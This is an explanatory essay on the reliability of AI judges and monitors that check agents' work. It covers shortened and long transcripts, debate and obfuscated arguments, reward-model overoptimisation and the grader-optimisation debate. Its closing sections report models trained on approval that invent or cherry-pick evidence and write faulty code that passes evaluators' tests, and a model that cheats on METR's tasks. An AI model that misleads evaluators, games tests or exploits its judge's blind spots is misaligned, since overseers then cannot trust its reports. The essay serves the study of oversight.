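The benefit of inspecting the environment varied widely by task. For GPT-5-mini, inspection added 31 percentage points on presentation tasks but only 2 on database tasks. This fits the contrast between clicks and typed commands in the study by Setia and colleagues, since a database command also specifies what it changes. DeepSeek also gained the most on presentations (25 points) and the least on databases (6), but its results on the other tasks fit the pattern less well.

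Inspection also doesn't replace the need for a capable model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 from the transcripts alone, more than GPT-5-mini scored with tools. Giving DeepSeek more rounds of inspection improved its verdicts, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5-mini scored 0.72 at its low reasoning setting, 0.76 at medium and 0.74 at high.

### When the transcript is shortened

Judges do not always receive the whole transcript. A system may present several small steps as one larger action, record only the result of work handed to a second agent, or remove older steps to save space. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, applied each of these changes to transcripts from four benchmarks, without changing what the agent had done. Seven language models judged the full and shortened versions using four procedures. The table gives the share of correct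 verdicts on the full transcripts that became wrong or unusable on the shortened versions.

| Judging procedure | Steps merged | Work delegated | Older steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 16.4% | 17.3% | 14.1% |
| May request missing steps | 25.0% | 23.6% | 18.2% |
| Must identify supporting evidence | 34.5% | 34.0% | 18.7% |
| Must identify evidence, then review the verdict | 49.3% | 50.2% | 30.7% |
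| All procedures | 31.0% | 30.9% | 20.3% |

Judges that answered directly gave the most wrong verdicts, although answering directly looks like the most reliable procedure. When Sheshanarayana and Goli merged steps in the transcripts, 15.8% of these judges' verdicts became wrong and only 0.7% disappeared. When judges had to identify evidence and then review their verdict, 9.4% of verdicts became wrong and 39.9% disappeared. A missing verdict is often better than a wrong one, because someone can respond by supplying the full transcript. Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts overall.

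The 31% counts verdicts that were right and then became wrong, but not those that went from wrong to right, so it isn't the drop in the judges' accuracy. Some of the initially correct verdicts were probably lucky guesses, which may easily change when the judge reads a different version of the transcript. On ATBench, a safety benchmark in the study, most judges had a balanced accuracy of between 51% and 66% with the full transcript, where guessing would give 50%.

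In a smaller follow-up test with two models and two benchmarks, asking the judge again with the same shortened transcript recovered between 23% and 33% of the lost verdicts, while restoring the exact steps recovered between 74% and 83%. So missing information caused much of the loss, but part of it seems to come from judges giving different answers when asked the same question again.

### What the final state leaves out

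Some harms leave no trace in the environment. In the study by Setia and colleagues, the transcript judge alone caught ten harms. Eight of these were OS-Harm runs where the agent went along with a harmful or planted instruction but left the environment unchanged. A judge that sees only the final state can't tell whether an agent tried to do something harmful and failed, or never tried.

The final state may also look right after the agent has broken a rule. In Mohammadi's support desk, a customer who qualifies for a full refund receives the correct amount even if the agent skips the required check. Skipping it could be costly with the next customer.

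An agent that does nothing can also pass a check of the final state. If a customer asks for a refund that the shop doesn't owe, no money should move. An agent that crashes on its first step leaves the payment records in the same condition as one that checks the policy and refuses. Mohammadi cites earlier studies in which runs received credit from such checks even though they broke the procedure or returned nothing.

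Fixed checks can also fail because agents take routes the checks' designers did not foresee. In the browser test, the benchmark's original checks caught all 15 harms of the kind they were written for and none of the other 7. The file-system checks caught 8 of 44. These figures don't show how often such checks fail in ordinary use, because Setia and colleagues deliberately varied how each harm came about. They also note that a program that compares the whole monitored system before and after a run would detect many changes that a check on a single file misses.

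Without a record of the starting state, it can be hard to tell what the agent changed, which is why the state judge could not recognise a deleted file. A judge can also blame the agent for something that was already there. One of the two file-system harms credited to the transcript judge alone involved suspicious entries in a network settings file. The entries seem to have been there before the agent started, so the label may be wrong and the state judge right.

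Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by comparing each environment's database before and after the run. Their environments are 1,000 simulated services, such as online shops, generated for training agents. Code extracts the relevant differences, and a language model reads them with the transcript before deciding whether the agent completed the task. The model can also return a verdict of "environment error", because a timeout or faulty tool can make a competent agent appear to fail, and a check using code alone might record this as the agent's failure.

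The judge in the design by Wang and colleagues also has both sources, but code collects the state evidence after every run. The combined judge decided how much to inspect, and it inspected less once it had the transcript. The comparison in the Wang design still covers only what the database records. In the mailing-group case, neither the transcript nor such a database would show whether the outsider had opened the slide deck.

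## Why are long, opaque or expert plans harder to judge?

A judge with the whole transcript and free access to the environment may still give the wrong verdict because it doesn't understand what it sees. The transcript may be too long to read, it may contain text whose effect nobody can work out by reading it, or the judge may know less about the subject than the agent does.

### Long transcripts

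Suppose a judge reads each step of a transcript correctly with probability 0.99, and its mistakes on different steps are independent. It then reads n steps without a mistake with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.90 for 10 steps, 0.37 for 100 and less than 0.01 for 500.

Real mistakes aren't independent and often cluster, which can make the true figure better or worse. A judge that doesn't know a certain command misreads it every time, but reads transcripts without that command correctly. If a judge reads nine transcripts in ten perfectly and misreads a tenth of the steps in the other one, its average accuracy per step is still 0.99, but it reads about 90% of 100-step transcripts without a mistake.

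Clustered mistakes also make a second opinion less useful. If each judge misreads a given step once in 100 times, two judges with independent mistakes would both misread it once in 10,000 times, but two copies of the same model might both misread it almost once in 100. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern that AI systems doing research may produce more correlated outputs than human researchers do, because the systems share weights, data and training processes.

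The judge's chance of reading every step correctly falls further if later steps are harder to read, for instance because a command refers to a file that the agent renamed much earlier. If accuracy is 0.99 on each of the first 50 steps and 0.97 on each of the next 50, the judge reads all 100 correctly 13% of the time.

All these figures include every misreading, though many don't affect the verdict and a later step may correct an earlier misreading. A judge can also read every step correctly and still approve a bad result. For example, an agent might be tidying someone's photo collection, stored on a laptop and a backup drive. At step 12, it deletes the laptop copy because the drive has the same photos. At step 70, it clears the drive because an inventory from step 3 lists those photos on the laptop. Each deletion removes a duplicate, according to the record the agent consulted, but together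 they destroy the collection. To catch this, the judge has to compare the two steps, and the number of possible pairs rises from 4,950 in a 100-step transcript to 124,750 in a 500-step one.

Small tests can't show whether a judge is accurate enough for long transcripts. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean support-desk runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, a job made up of ten such runs would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm.

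In most recent measurements, judges do worse on longer transcripts. *StepShield* (2026) tested how well a language-model judge detected rogue agents, using a score that depended on when it raised the alarm. The score fell from 0.71 on runs of 3–8 steps to 0.59 on 9–14 steps and 0.47 on 15–20. Three other detectors, at least some of them much simpler, lost an even larger share of their scores. The long and short runs were different runs, so length may not explain all of the decline. Showing the judge more history helped only up to a point. It scored 0.52 when it saw just the current step, 0.59 when it also saw the previous five, and 0.55 when it saw all the previous steps.

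*The Oversight Gap* (2026) isolates length better, because it pads transcripts with turns irrelevant to the right answer, for totals of 2 to 64 turns. When the transcripts lacked the information the monitors needed, accuracy stayed near 50% at every length. When the transcripts included it, average accuracy declined smoothly as they grew longer, but no single monitor followed that pattern. Two of the seven were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. A developer would therefore have to test a monitor on long transcripts before relying on it for long jobs.

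More text can help when there is little to begin with. In *ObjexMT* (2025), six models identified the aim of a conversation more accurately as the conversations got longer, though about three quarters of the conversations had fewer than 4,000 characters. Shortening long transcripts isn't a safe solution, because when steps were missing, the judges that Sheshanarayana and Goli tested misjudged many cases they had otherwise judged correctly.

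### Complete but unreadable plans

Even a short, complete plan can have effects that are hard to predict. Suppose the agent proposes to delete every photo that an attached classifier scores as blurry, and the classifier is a list of ten million numbers. If the judge has those numbers and the photos, the description is complete, so any mistake the judge makes about the outcome is a mistake in prediction. The judge could in principle do the arithmetic by hand, but in practice it has to run the classifier on a copy of the photos and see which ones are deleted.

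Ordinary code is less opaque, but a reader still has to work out what it does. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) replaced a programming language's keywords with unfamiliar symbols, gave models the language's rules and asked them to predict a program's state. GPT-4o-mini got between 6% and 22% right, far below its results with the standard keywords. The model seems to have relied more on what the words usually mean than on the rules it was given.

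GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when new, and stronger models cope better with strange notation. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) renamed the terms in the rules of 35 games and asked models to work out the position several moves later. Accuracy fell only mildly. Of the three kinds of renaming, random strings reduced accuracy least and ordinary dictionary words reduced it most, probably because their everyday meanings conflicted with the rules. Strange notation may therefore be a smaller problem for a capable judge than familiar words used misleadingly. For example, a judge could misread a function called "archive" that deletes files, even if it would have read the same function correctly under a meaningless name.

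Unfamiliar concepts are harder to deal with than unfamiliar symbols. An expert or a capable AI may reach a conclusion in a few steps by using concepts that the judge lacks. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that translating this reasoning into terms the judge knows may make it far too long for the AI to write out, even when the AI's own version is short. For example, if translation squares the number of steps, 10,000 steps become 100 million.

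### A judge that knows less than the agent

A chess beginner sees the same board as a grandmaster but can't tell a brilliant sacrifice from a blunder. A beginner who has to approve the grandmaster's moves could reject every sacrifice, but that would rule out some of the best moves.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses the term *informed oversight problem* for the general difficulty of rewarding an agent correctly when it knows things about its own action that the overseer doesn't. In his example, the agent has to write an original analysis of some topic, using a library as its source, and the judge has to decide whether the work is plagiarised. An agent that copied a passage knows which book it came from, but the judge may have to search the whole library. This is true even if the judge is a better writer and critic than the agent, because those skills don't help it find the right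 book. Training on the judge's scores then rewards copying whenever the judge fails to find the source.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a penalty that grows as the chance of detection shrinks. Suppose an agent can copy from a library of a million books, and the judge has time to check 100 at random. The judge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the source of a copied passage. If copying earns the agent one extra point, a 20,000-point penalty for getting caught averages two points each time it copies, which outweighs the gain. An agent that understands the rule should therefore write its own analysis.

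But an agent that learns only from experience would copy about 10,000 times, on average, before its first penalty, and would be rewarded each time. The judge would also have to be extremely careful about false accusations, because an honest writer whose sentence happened to resemble one in a book would receive the same large penalty. The idea seems more useful where the judge can already detect a reasonable fraction of violations.

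### Is checking easier than inventing?

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can't check the plans that matter most if they could not have made those plans themselves. He reasons that a powerful AI considers options people never think of, and that its outputs act through a world people only partly understand. He compares this to showing a correct design for an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. He writes that an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than humans in the field those plans concern.

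Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He says it doesn't fit practical experience in research and development, where verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". The point is one item in a long list of disagreements, and he offers little argument for it.

The two are partly talking about different kinds of checking. Engineers usually verify a design by building it and testing it. Someone in the thirteenth century who built the air conditioner could feel that it cools the air, but wouldn't learn what happens if the refrigerant leaks. Yudkowsky's claim is about inspecting a plan before anyone carries it out, which requires people to foresee all its effects, while much practical verification covers only one property.

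A mathematical proof fits Christiano's claim best. When a proof is written in a formal language, a program can check each step, even if the proof took centuries to find. The proof's validity depends only on its text, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are less reliable, and mathematicians have accepted some incorrect ones for years.

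A program with tests is an intermediate case. The tests are quick to run, and no one has to understand the code to run them, but they cover only the inputs somebody chose. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 still passes 1,000 random tests about 37% of the time. One that fails only on 29 February will almost certainly pass any test suite whose author didn't think of leap years. The tests may also be wrong, and Wei and colleagues had to repair their programmed checks for this reason.

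Reading the plan is much less informative for a drug candidate. Chemists can check a molecule's structure and purity in the laboratory, but they need trials to learn whether it helps patients, and rare or delayed side effects may appear only after it goes on sale. A chemist can propose a molecule in far less time than it takes to test one. Finding a drug that works is still harder than testing a single candidate, largely because the search involves testing so many. So verifying a drug is easier than finding one, in Christiano's sense, but people can learn little from inspection alone, as Yudkowsky argues.

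A policy is even harder to judge. Suppose a government lowers the speed limit nationwide and road deaths fall over the next five years. Cars also become safer in that time and fuel prices rise, and nobody can rerun those years with the old limit. A trial in a few regions would help, but it might miss effects that appear only when the whole country changes. People may also disagree about how to weigh lives against travel time.

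Judging by these cases, Christiano seems right that people can often check things they couldn't have invented. But his argument from research and development relies heavily on trials, which take time and sometimes do harm. It is a much weaker argument for approving an unfamiliar plan on paper when the plan will have irreversible effects outside the laboratory.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

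One proposal for helping the judge is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides who is right. Debate is meant to let the judge settle a large question by checking one small part of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library runs on the company's servers. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

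Debate works if the honest debater can find the flaw in the opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that dishonest debaters could often keep the honest debater from finding it. An *obfuscated argument* has a fatal error, and both debaters know its conclusion is false, but neither knows where the error is.

A simple illustration is a debate about a very large number that mathematicians can quickly show is not prime, though nobody knows how to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors other than itself. It picks a value X and argues that no such factor lies below X and none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. The dishonest debater can then split either range again, and the debate will almost always end on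 a small range that really contains no factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge might notice how different the two sides' arguments are. Their physics questions worried them more. For every one they studied, including a problem about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, it seemed possible to build a false argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one. To build one, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then supports that claim with another chosen in the same way, and keeps going. After many rounds, either the debater is defending something true or it has collected enough false assumptions to prove whatever it chooses.

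A judge who checks only a sample of the steps in a long argument will usually miss a single false one. If one step in 1,000 is false and the judge checks 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 2%. Rejecting every long argument would also reject honest ones, which can be just as long and may also depend on every step. In some honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the judge needed to be at least 99% confident about individual steps, which they thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough to search for flaws or if its conclusion would hold despite a few.

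Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a debate format in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the *prover*, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The two debate that subclaim in the same way until they reach a question that a person can answer. If the prover correctly said whether the probability was too high or too low, it gains points in proportion to the estimator's error.

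Suppose an argument has 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and add that exactly one is false, so the argument fails. The prover can't point to a probability that is badly wrong, so it gets almost no reward. More generally, the theorem shows that an estimator can avoid losing to any dishonest prover while using not much more computation than the prover.

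An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subquestion in its argument correctly and the argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A critic would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. But a chain of 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the whole chain fail.

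The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With a depth of 3, that is 1/256 for a ρ of 4, and one hundred-millionth for a ρ of 100. A payoff that small would be very hard to use in training. If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even if the claim is true. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it means the protocol offers little help with a long plan in which every step is essential. The theorem also assumes that the person's answer at the end is correct. A revision dated July 2026 corrects an error in how an earlier version of the proof defined stability.

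### Weak judges and strong debaters

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a simpler form of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, and a critic, another instance of the same model, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. The last column shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong answers.

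| Task | Debaters (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

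The three large gains are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. They came mainly from judges that stopped approving wrong answers. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less when it had the critic's opinion. The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since it is larger in the second pair than in the first. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five pairs, the explanation is still a hypothesis. They also found that a single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

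Debate has also helped human judges, though modestly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical topics. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), but guessing would give 50% because each question had two possible answers. Reading a single advocate made no significant difference. Combining several people's votes, giving some more weight than others, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

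Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debaters had not discussed, but the evidence for this is weak because the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% has a p-value of 1.0. Among language-model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In most other settings, the models showed no gain comparable to that of the human judges.

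Neither study trained its debaters to win. Carro's debaters also had only three turns of about 100 words each, which left little room for the long, branching arguments that Barnes and Christiano found hard to refute.

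## What happens when an AI is optimised for the judge's score?

A judge's errors do more damage once somebody uses its scores to choose between plans. In the mailing-group example, the error from missing information averaged out to zero across all the groups that looked alike in a transcript. That holds only if the selection of plans doesn't depend on the judge's errors. If a developer or an agent produces many plans and keeps the one with the highest score, the judge has usually overrated that plan.

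### Choosing the best of 1,000 plans

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 plans for the same job, and a judge scores each plan at its true value plus a random error. True values and errors are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge is unbiased, since a plan picked at random has an expected error of 0.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. True value and error vary equally, so each makes up half of any given score on average. The winning plan therefore has an expected true value of about 2.3, and the judge overrates it by the same amount on average.

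| Plans compared | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

A larger search still finds better plans, but the improvement slows, and the overrating grows as fast as the plans improve. A judge without errors would pick a plan worth 3.24 on average from the same 1,000, so the errors reduce the possible gain by about 30%.

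The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. They proposed discounting each score according to its reliability. Here that means halving every score, which gives the correct expected value for the top-scoring plan but doesn't change which plan ranks first. Discounting changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a plan that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 4/2 = 2, while a plan that scores 5 with an error variance of 3 has one of 5/4 = 1.25.

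To apply the remedy, someone has to know how the true values and errors are distributed. If they underestimate the errors for one kind of plan, a wide search will tend to pick plans of that kind.

### When huge errors are common

In the example, huge errors are as rare as huge true values. Suppose instead that the errors follow a Cauchy distribution. Its curve is also bell-shaped, but it has *heavy tails*, so extreme values are much more common. About 32 of the 1,000 plans now have an error above 10, whereas a true value above 4 turns up only about once in 30 such searches.

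The highest-scoring plan typically scores around 460, almost all of it error, and its expected true value is about 0.006. Choosing the better of two plans would have given an expected true value of 0.24. With errors like these, searching more plans eventually removes the gain from a small search. A real judge might make such errors if, for example, a rare string of characters made a reward model return an absurdly high score.

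*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, shows that a common safeguard doesn't solve this problem. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, they usually apply this safeguard, which penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is large when the trained model often produces outputs that the original would almost never produce.

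Suppose one in 10 million of the original model's outputs mistakenly gets a score of one million, and training raises this to one in 1,000. The average score rises by about 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.008, compared with about 1.4 for picking the best of 10 ordinary outputs. So the penalty barely increases. The true value also barely changes, because 999 in 1,000 outputs are as good as before.

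Kwa and colleagues prove that when the judge's errors have heavy tails, some trained models can score arbitrarily high on average while staying close to the original model and doing no more good than it did. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true value, relaxing the penalty for moving away from the original model allows true value to keep rising. They also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They therefore did not find the catastrophic case in the models they tested, but it remains a risk for future judges.

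Independence is a strong assumption, though. A judge that likes polished writing will overrate plans in which effort went into polish instead of substance. The plans' true value can then fall as their scores rise, even if no single error is enormous.

### Overoptimising a reward model

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this kind of fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people score every output would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true value. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised a language model for a small reward model's score and tracked how the large one's score changed. They tried two methods, picking the best of n outputs and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself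 to raise its score.

The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gain in the large model's score for each method, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model:

- best of n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

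The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. A developer who can see only the small model's score can't tell when the peak has passed.

Larger reward models and more training data allowed bigger gains before the decline. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning had no measurable benefit over stopping training earlier.

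The main weakness of the experiment is that its "true value" is a score from another reward model. This larger model has its own errors, and the smaller models trained on its outputs may share some of them, so the experiment could understate how far scores drift from what people want. The models are also small by 2026 standards.

Later work examined whether several judges are harder to exploit than one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a similar set-up with several reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Using the lowest score, or marking an output down when the models disagreed, practically eliminated the decline for best-of-n selection and reduced it for reinforcement learning. But *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that such groups reduce the problem without eliminating it,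 because the reward models often make the same mistakes, and when all of them overrate an output, even the lowest score is too high.

### An agent that wants high ratings

In best-of-n selection, the language model writes its outputs without regard to the judge, and errors get through only because someone picks the output with the highest score. An agent that understands its judge could instead look for plans that the judge will overrate. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people should therefore never try to build an agent whose goal is to get high evaluations of its plans. He calls pursuing this goal *grader-optimisation*.

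In one parable, a mother wants her son to take school seriously. She can make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first, the boy behaves much the same either way. But the boy who cares about ratings notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher when they put him near the teacher. As he gets cleverer, he finds more and bigger flaws in her ratings, until his plans have nothing to do with schoolwork. The boy who cares about working hard can also misjudge a plan, but he has no reason to look for plans he'll misjudge, because following them would mean doing less work.

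The first boy consults a model of his mother in his head and only needs plans that this imagined mother would rate highly. His motive therefore doesn't depend on observation tampering, where an agent changes what the judge observes. Turner says the argument would apply even if the goal were to find plans that Albert Einstein would have rated highly after thinking about them for a while.

Turner also distinguishes an agent's goal from the way people trained it. A developer can reward an agent each time it touches a diamond without the agent ever coming to want rewards or ratings. He also doesn't object to an agent evaluating its own plans. A person whose only goal in life is to find the plan they would rate as most fun is a grader-optimiser, but someone can think of five ways to spend the day with a brother and pick the one that sounds most fun without being one.

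He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a judge that could withstand an agent as intelligent as the judge, and about 90% confident even if the judge was reasonably smarter than the agent. He therefore rejected approval-directed agents if their possible actions included something as open-ended as a three-paragraph text. He expected little trouble of this kind if the agent could choose only from a short list of actions.

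Someone objected that a judge could give a score of 1 to a single, fully specified plan, such as sitting on a chair and chewing gum in a particular way, and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed that no plan could fool this judge. But the judge can approve only what its designer has already thought of, and people want a capable AI to find plans they couldn't have written themselves.

### Where would the right values come from?

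Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, accepted that an agent might trick its evaluator but thought Turner had compared a flawed judge with flawless values. The mother's attempt to instil a love of hard work can also go wrong. Her son might come to value challenging work and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Or suppose a developer is training an agent to make diamonds, and the agent holds a picture of diamonds in front of its own camera. If the developer doesn't notice and rewards the agent, it may learn to value pictures of diamonds. It would then use all its intelligence to pursue those pictures, without wanting to deceive anyone. Shah therefore thinks people need accurate oversight to instil good values.

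Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. Two pupils will probably both do well at school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other slightly more about learning. But a judge that an agent is trying to exploit has to be right about every plan the agent can find, because the agent needs only one badly overrated plan to exploit it.

This is an advantage if the values are close to the intended ones, but Shah's examples show that they may not be. He also doubted that an agent with good values would stay safe as it became more intelligent, and pointed out that people who could edit their own brains might well ruin themselves. He thought a judge needn't be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit the judge's remaining errors. Such a judge could read all the reasoning behind a plan, and reject any plan that would make the agent much more intelligent without improving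 the judge to match.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thought Turner's real target was simple judges that never change, can't recognise that a plan seems shady and face an enormous range of options. A judge doesn't need to have any of these weaknesses. Byrnes also argued that Turner's alternative only hides the conflict. An agent that values diamonds acts on its own understanding of what a diamond is. If this differs from the programmer's, the agent may find a way to make diamonds that it considers brilliant but the programmer considers a loophole. After the two talked, Turner concluded that his own unclear writing had caused much of their apparent disagreement. He then clarified that using a judge is fine, and that the problem arises when the judge's output is the main or only thing the agent is trying to increase.

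Paul Christiano's objection was more practical. He argued that searching for plans that score well is a useful technique, which developers may build into AI systems or the systems may learn in training, and he knew of no safe substitute. Advice to avoid such systems would work only if the technique turned out not to be very effective or if everybody could be persuaded to give it up. Otherwise, people need a way to plan towards a better target. Turner answered that he accepted planning itself but opposed using a judge's output as its target, because the judge would then have to be protected against every plan the agent might think of.

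In a separate discussion, Christiano asked why AI supervisors wouldn't improve along with the AI they supervise. If a planning AI can learn to devise new kinds of dangerous plans, the AI checking those plans might also learn to recognise them. The opposing worry was that nobody can safely train the checker on real examples as complex and dangerous as the plans it will eventually face. Christiano's question doesn't prove that evaluators will keep up, but a pessimist has to explain why the planner would generalise and the checker wouldn't.

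Wei Dai doubted that an agent with values of its own would be as safe from bad ideas as Turner suggested. He argued that many people have values and still adopt crazy ideologies, sometimes after honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. He added that charitable funders receive proposals written to win their approval, and they respond by improving their checks instead of giving up on evaluation. Turner thought the comparison failed because funders have to deal with some applicants who want to exploit them, whereas an AI's designer can choose not to create such an applicant.

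### Where the dispute stands

The participants never settled on a definition of grader-optimisation. Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The program starts without a plan, generates five possible changes at a time and adopts one if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds. Shah replied that this looked like a grader-optimiser, because the predicted number of diamonds is a score and the program searches for plans that raise it.

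Turner said that the difference depended partly on where the possible changes come from. An agent rewarded in training for making diamonds would mostly think of ways to make diamonds, while one rewarded for high ratings would have learned tricks for raising them, such as studying how the rating system works. He admitted that he still had no definition that satisfied him. Shah agreed that training history matters, but his original question had been how training produces the agent that thinks about diamonds.

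Turner's narrower claim seems sound. An agent that cares only about its ratings has a motive to fool its judge, and none of the replies refuted this. It is much less clear that developers can avoid creating this motive, since that depends on what different kinds of training produce, including training meant to remove it. An agent with good values is still subject to selection error, because it chooses plans by its own imperfect estimates. The judge in the first example overrated the winner by 2.3 although nobody was trying to deceive it. Turner expects this error to stay small because a sensible agent considers few plans and avoids suspicious ones, but that might limit how much the agent can achieve, as Dai suspected.

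Despite their disagreement, Shah and Turner made similar predictions. Shah thought that most AI systems built in the near to medium term would probably have goals about the world, even if developers trained them with methods such as debate. Turner also expected those methods to produce such goals and thought that, thankfully, grader-optimisers wouldn't arise.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, tested how training for approval affects a model's answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on scores meant to reflect what people approve of. The researchers applied it to one model that answered questions about long passages and another that wrote programs. Human evaluators then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared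 the evaluators' verdicts with the known answers.

After the training, evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the models weren't right more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs. On the reading questions, the trained model sometimes invented evidence or picked only the evidence that supported its answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators ran.

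The evaluators had little time, and people with an hour might have caught many more of the errors. Reviewers who later re-examined the study's code published a more serious criticism on the online forum LessWrong. They concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim.

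The two percentages are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The study still illustrates what can happen when a model can earn rewards more easily by persuading people than by being right. It provides little evidence about the model's motive, because rewarding convincing answers can make a model more convincing whether or not the model wants approval.

### Cheating on tests in 2026

Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR does not consider either figure robust.

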